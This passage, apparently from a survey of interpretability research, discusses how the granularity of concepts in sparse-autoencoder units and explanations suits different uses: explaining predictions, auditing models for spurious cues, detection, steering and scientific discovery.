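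The images come from CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, which its makers sorted into 20 groups of five. The model, a small image classifier, classified 67.7% of them correctly. It was confident in one class, or at least in one group, in nearly half of its decisions, and these included only 18% of its mistakes. In half of its mistakes, its probability was spread across at least four unrelated concepts. So most of its errors were not simply a choice of the wrong class within the right group, such as the wrong species of tree. Grouping the classes reduced uncertainty much more for some groups than for others. It removed 74% of the uncertainty for pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, which form the group *people*.

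A low score can mean either that the model is wrong or that the hierarchy is unsuitable. Sharks and whales look alike in a tiny photograph, so a model that relates them has learned something reasonable that zoologists have good reason to ignore. The botanist and the landscaper disagree in the same way. In other cases, the hierarchy is poor. CIFAR-100 has two groups of vehicles only because every group must have five members, and the model's confusions didn't follow that division. A high score isn't conclusive either, because adding up the probabilities in each group can never increase the uncertainty here, and even an arbitrary grouping may reduce it.

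Boggust and colleagues also used the method to test which level language models prefer. They gave five older models sentences to complete, such as one about where the Lake Louise Ski Resort is located. An existing test compares one specific answer ("Alberta") with one general answer ("Canada"). On that test, the larger version of BERT, a Google model, preferred the specific answer for 42% of location questions. When Boggust and colleagues instead compared the specific answer and everything below it in WordNet, a large database of word meanings, with everything above it, the figure rose to 97%.

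They conclude that language models strongly prefer specific answers. This conclusion fits BERT better than GPT-2, which preferred specific answers only 45% of the time for locations and 52% for occupations. The comparison also uses the most probable word at each level, so a level with more words has more chances to include a highly probable one. As with units and annotated images, the level a model appears to favour depends partly on how many labels each level has.

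In the medical part of the study, Boggust and colleagues examined the diagnosis and procedure codes that people, rather than a model, had assigned to 3,372 hospital notes. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a collection of patient records that researchers use to train models. The team arranged the codes in ICD-9, the international classification of diseases, which has 21,116 categories over seven levels. Two professional medical coders and two managers who oversee the use of the codes then explored the results.

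The experts were surprised at how often the notes had codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions. One coder said the job is to be as specific as possible, partly because insurers are then more likely to pay. A model trained on these notes could learn to use the vague codes too often and would still score well against the dataset's own labels. The classification itself was also part of the problem, since its next version, ICD-10, was designed to make codes more specific.

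Even these four experts judged the data differently. The coder who noticed that heart disease and diabetes were common and childbirth was rare thought this made sense for a large hospital. The managers, who are responsible for codes across a country, worried that a model trained on the notes would do badly in specialist clinics.

The study involved only seven experts, three for language and four for medicine, and didn't compare the method with any other. The method also reveals little about images on which a model is confident and correct, because there is no confusion to analyse. A model could label every shark and whale correctly and still represent the two as closely related. Detecting this would require examining the model's activations, which Boggust and colleagues suggest as future work. They also acknowledge that a formal hierarchy represents collective knowledge and leaves out both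 differences between individuals, such as doctors with different training, and knowledge that is hard to write down.

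## Which level serves which use

Like the coders and managers who examined the hospital notes, people who use a model's units have different jobs. They may want to explain one prediction to a lay user, check whether the model relies on a wrong cue, change how it behaves, or find something scientists haven't described yet. A level that suits one job may suit another poorly.

### One unit or four

Suppose 100 photographs show birds, and a general bird unit fires on 70 of them. It misses ten robins, ten gulls and ten owls because absorption has given each of these kinds its own unit.

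| Units used | Birds caught | Recall | Labels to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| bird, robin | 80 | 0.80 | 2 |
| bird, robin, gull, owl | 100 | 1.00 | 4 |
| robin, gull, owl | 30 | 0.30 | 3 |

The first label accounts for 70 birds and each of the other three for ten. If each unit also fires on five photographs without birds, different ones for each unit, then using all four units instead of the first alone lowers precision from 0.93 to 0.83 but raises F1 from 0.80 to 0.91.

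Whether the extra labels are worth having depends on how they are used. A program that flags birds can check four units almost as easily as one. Someone explaining a single photograph of a robin needs only the robin unit's label, because no other unit fires. If they had only the general unit, they would have nothing to show. The extra labels are a burden for someone reviewing the whole model, since 50 concepts, each split across four units, need 200 labels.

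### Explaining one prediction

The best explanation of a model's output depends on what the user wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a model that labels a dog a husky. General dog features help a user who wonders why the model detected a dog, but a user who expected another breed needs specific features such as the fur pattern or the blue eyes. A useful explanation is specific enough to tell users something they don't already know, but not so fine that the relevant detail is lost in a long list.

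In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how many concepts an explanation can include. They showed 125 people photographs of scenes, along with either explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example images. People in the concept groups ticked the concepts they could see, which determined a score for each of four possible scenes. The scene with the highest score counted as that person's prediction of the model's answer.

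| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | 11.6 s | not tested | 60.0% |

In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people took almost half a minute longer per image with 32 concepts than with 8, and their predictions didn't improve. When they could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing how accurate each explanation was, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32. The researchers therefore recommend fewer than 32. That limit may not apply to SAE units, because people in the study had to judge every concept on the list, including absent ones, while an explanation based on SAE units could show only the few that fire. The study also varied the number of concepts rather than their level.

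The same paper gives reason to doubt that finer concepts are easier for a model to recognise. Explaining a species prediction by the bird's striped breast suggests that the model recognises striped breasts more easily than the species. But on an adjusted measure of accuracy, the median was 2.3% for CUB's attributes and 65.9% for its species. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the species scores came from a model trained to recognise species, while the attribute scores came from a simple classifier on top of a general-purpose network. Noisy attribute labels would also widen the gap. Even so, researchers can't assume that a model recognises a species by first recognising its attributes.

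Explanations based on parts can instead overwhelm people. *HIVE* (2021) reports 19 studies of four explanation methods, with 50 people in each study. Two of the methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare regions of a photograph with patches from training images. ProtoPNet uses ten patches for each of 200 bird species, and ProtoTree arranges its patches in a decision tree with 511 decision points. The full tree overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the main studies asked participants to make only the last two decisions.

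Participants saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. When the model was right, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. With heatmaps of the important regions, they succeeded 71.2% of the time, though for a different model. People's ratings of how similar two patches looked barely correlated with ProtoTree's (0.06). A patch of a wing doesn't show whether the model matched the wing's shape, its colour or something else, so an explanation that shows a part may also need to name an attribute.

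*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the activation values and grouped the patches by species, which isn't how many of these models work. These choices limit what the scores show about the original methods, but they don't explain why people and ProtoTree disagreed about similarity.

### Studies that vary the detail

Newer user studies mostly compare methods. For example, *ConEx* (2026) kept the ten most influential concepts per class for every method it tested. None of the studies here explained the same predictions by parts, objects and attributes in turn, so none directly tested which of these serves lay users best.

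*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares broad concepts with narrower ones extracted from them. Machine learning experts and lay people both tended to choose the narrower concept as the more coherent group of images. But the images in a narrower group will usually look more alike, whether or not the group explains anything better.

In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) varied the level of detail directly, although in written rules instead of a model's units. Their 99 participants learned made-up rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each rule, they read two examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without help. Some read full explanations, while others read ones that merged details ("water or mud" instead of "water"), left out details that every example shared, or did both.

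People were more accurate with explanations that merged details than with full explanations (p = 0.009). Leaving details out had no significant effect on accuracy, but the group whose explanations both merged and omitted details was also faster. The overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049), and one group had only 15 people, so the result needs repeating.

The study's definition of an irrelevant detail is useful beyond this experiment. A detail is irrelevant for a chosen set of cases if simplifying the rules and cases first gives the same answers as solving the full version and then simplifying. Water and mud can share a description here because both mean that the plant needs water. This suggests using the coarsest description that keeps every difference that could change the answer. Those differences depend on the cases the user cares about.

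Lay users may not appreciate a coarser concept. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five image snippets of what the AI had supposedly seen. For a man walking on the tracks, the snippets might show only people walking on tracks, people doing various things on tracks, or only people standing on tracks. Average ratings out of 100 were 62.8 for the exact match, 54.8 for the general concept and 56.6 for the consistently wrong action. People rated the AI no higher for generalising than for making a systematic mistake. A written label such as "being on the tracks" might have helped, but participants had to write their own labels.

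### Auditing for a wrong cue

An auditor wants to know whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as the snow around a husky. A unit for "dogs outdoors" would be too coarse, because it would include the snow in a concept that sounds reasonable, and the auditor would miss it. Separate units for fresh snow, slush and snowy branches might be too fine, because each could have too small an effect for the auditor to notice.

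Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers. One of the models was a husky-and-wolf classifier that relied on the background. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied the model's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps. By the last of three sessions, people who had trained without heatmaps were right 63% of the time, compared with 84% for those who had trained with the best heatmap method.

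Heatmaps also helped with two families of leaves, where the best method raised accuracy in the last session from 79% to 86%. They didn't help with a model that confused kit foxes and red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which region a model relies on but not which feature of that region it uses. A highlighted background is enough to reveal the problem with the huskies, but a highlighted ear doesn't show whether the model responds to its shape or its width. This fits the finding that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. With only three pairs of classes, other differences between the tasks could explain the pattern, but it makes sense that an auditor needs more detail when the classes are harder to tell apart.

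People can also miss a visible cue. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, returned to the railway task with 59 people and varied whether the example images all repeated the background of the classified photograph. A repeated background implied that the AI was using it, which should have counted against the AI. The instructions had warned participants that too much similarity might mean the AI wouldn't work well on new images. Yet average ratings did not differ significantly, at 55.0 with a repeated background and 53.6 with varied ones. Only five participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 clearly preferred repeated ones.

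These images showed the background together with a person, an action and a position. Müller and Klausing note that people did detect biases in earlier studies, where the explanations showed a single feature by itself, such as a watermark on an X-ray. This is a reason to give an auditor a separate unit for the background, with its own label. The auditor can then check the unit by editing the background, as Klotz and colleagues did with other attributes.

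Looking at one level at a time also helps. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a neuron in a bird classifier using only parts, then only species, shapes and colours, and then all of these together. Explanations have a maximum length, so strong concepts at one level can crowd out weaker ones at another. An auditor who reads only the combined explanation could miss the weaker concepts.

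An explanation can worsen an audit by making mistakes look convincing. In HIVE's bird studies, participants who saw one prediction at a time with its explanation accepted between 54% and 67% of the wrong predictions, depending on the explanation method.

### Detecting a concept people already know

Once an auditor suspects a particular cue, they need to know how well units can detect it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests for SAEs trained on language models. One test ranks units by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without a concept, then trains a simple classifier on the top one, two or five.

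In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's tests on an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 units. On the original five datasets, accuracy rose from 72.2% with one unit to 85.2% with five. On a newer collection of 113 datasets, it rose from 76.3% to 80.0%. Chanin found the test with the newer collection the most reliable, so the smaller gain is probably the better estimate.

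Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that accuracy kept improving with more units on almost every dataset, while the width of the dictionary made almost no difference. Wide dictionaries readily split and absorb features, but the comparison averaged over different numbers of units, so it could hide a loss that affects only single units.

If labeled examples are available, a supervised probe is usually a better detector than any single unit. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compared the two on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. For helices, a probe trained on the model's activations had an F1 of 0.85, and the best single SAE unit had 0.73. For strands, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. A probe trained on all the SAE's units reached about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1 in the main part of the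 model and about 82% in the part that generates the structure, so the information was still in the SAE.

A probe removes the need to choose between one bird unit and four, because it learns whichever combination fits the labels. But it can find only what someone has thought to label, so an auditor who doesn't yet suspect that snow matters still needs units to browse.

### Changing a model's behaviour

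Researchers can also use a unit as a handle by setting its activation to a value they choose, which they call steering. In the method that *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses, they encode an activation $x$, set one unit to $\alpha$, decode the result and add back the part of $x$ that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If the unit's activation was $z_f$ and its direction is $d_f$, everything else cancels:

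$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

In the bird example, setting the bird unit to zero changes only the 70 photographs on which it fires. On the other 30, $z_f$ is already zero, and the robin, gull and owl units still contribute the information that there is a bird. Raising the bird unit to a high value adds the bird direction to every photograph. One general unit may therefore be enough to add a concept, but removing the concept here means switching off all four units. Switching off the robin unit would also remove whatever is distinctive about robins. Karvonen and colleagues similarly note that changing a few key units can be enough to alter behaviour, but that setting units to zero removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all the units that represent it.

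A unit used to control a model can also be too coarse. In SAEBench's RAVEL test, researchers try to change a language model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that people there speak French. They copy the activations of selected units from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check both answers. The task needs separate units for attributes such as country and language, because a single unit for everything about Paris would change them together.

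Matryoshka SAEs, which have less absorption, did best on RAVEL and on detection with a single unit. This suggests that general units without gaps make better handles. They also did best on two tests that set groups of units to zero, but Chanin, a SAEBench author, found both tests unreliable. When the tests removed 500 units, scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With smaller groups, one test's results for the same SAE varied widely between runs. The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs as handles therefore comes mainly from RAVEL.

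None of these tests compares a general unit directly with the specific units beneath it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares isolated units with crowded ones, which have many similar directions nearby. It found that crowded units needed a smaller push to make a language model refuse a request, and suggests this is because steering is never perfectly targeted, so pushing one unit also affects its neighbours. Specific units produced by splitting may well be crowded, since units for robins and gulls, for example, share the bird direction. If so, each might need only a small push but be hard to push without affecting the others.

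Steering may work better when it deliberately uses the overlap between units. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining units with similar directions steers a model better than choosing units by their statistical link to a behaviour.

That link can be a poor predictor of even the direction of the effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared regression coefficients, which researchers can use to pick units for a task, with the effects of steering those units slightly. The typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times larger than the steering effect, and in four comparisons it had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of task-unit pairs. So even when a unit matches "bird" or a concept at another level well, researchers still have to test whether they can steer with it. On Boltz-1, supervised probes were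 also more reliable for steering. Steering along the coil probe's direction changed how much of a protein formed coils, but steering the best coil unit didn't.

### Scientific discovery

Fine units suit discovery better than coarse ones. A biologist learns nothing new from a unit for "helix" and could miss a new kind of helix grouped under it. The main drawback of fine units is the time needed to recognise near-duplicates and check each candidate, perhaps with an experiment. But a scientist can merge two narrow units after looking at them, whereas splitting a broad one means training another SAE or finding the distinction some other way.

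*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether an SAE could find known categories that had been withheld from its training. The researchers trained the SAE on DINOv3 and scored its units against the labels in ADE20K. About 75% of the patches that activated a unit most strongly belonged to a single class, but only 26% of the classes had a unit that matched them well enough to count as found. Units that are fairly pure but miss most classes are more useful to a scientist looking for leads than to an auditor, who must not miss the one cue that matters. Rediscovering known classes such as ceilings and toilets is also easier to verify than a real discovery, because people have already outlined these objects in the images.

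In biology, the Boltz-1 study cites a companion paper that found units for functional patterns missing from Swiss-Prot, including one around a histidine (an amino acid) in the active site of kinases. Swiss-Prot had no label for that pattern, so a supervised probe could not have been trained on Swiss-Prot to find it.
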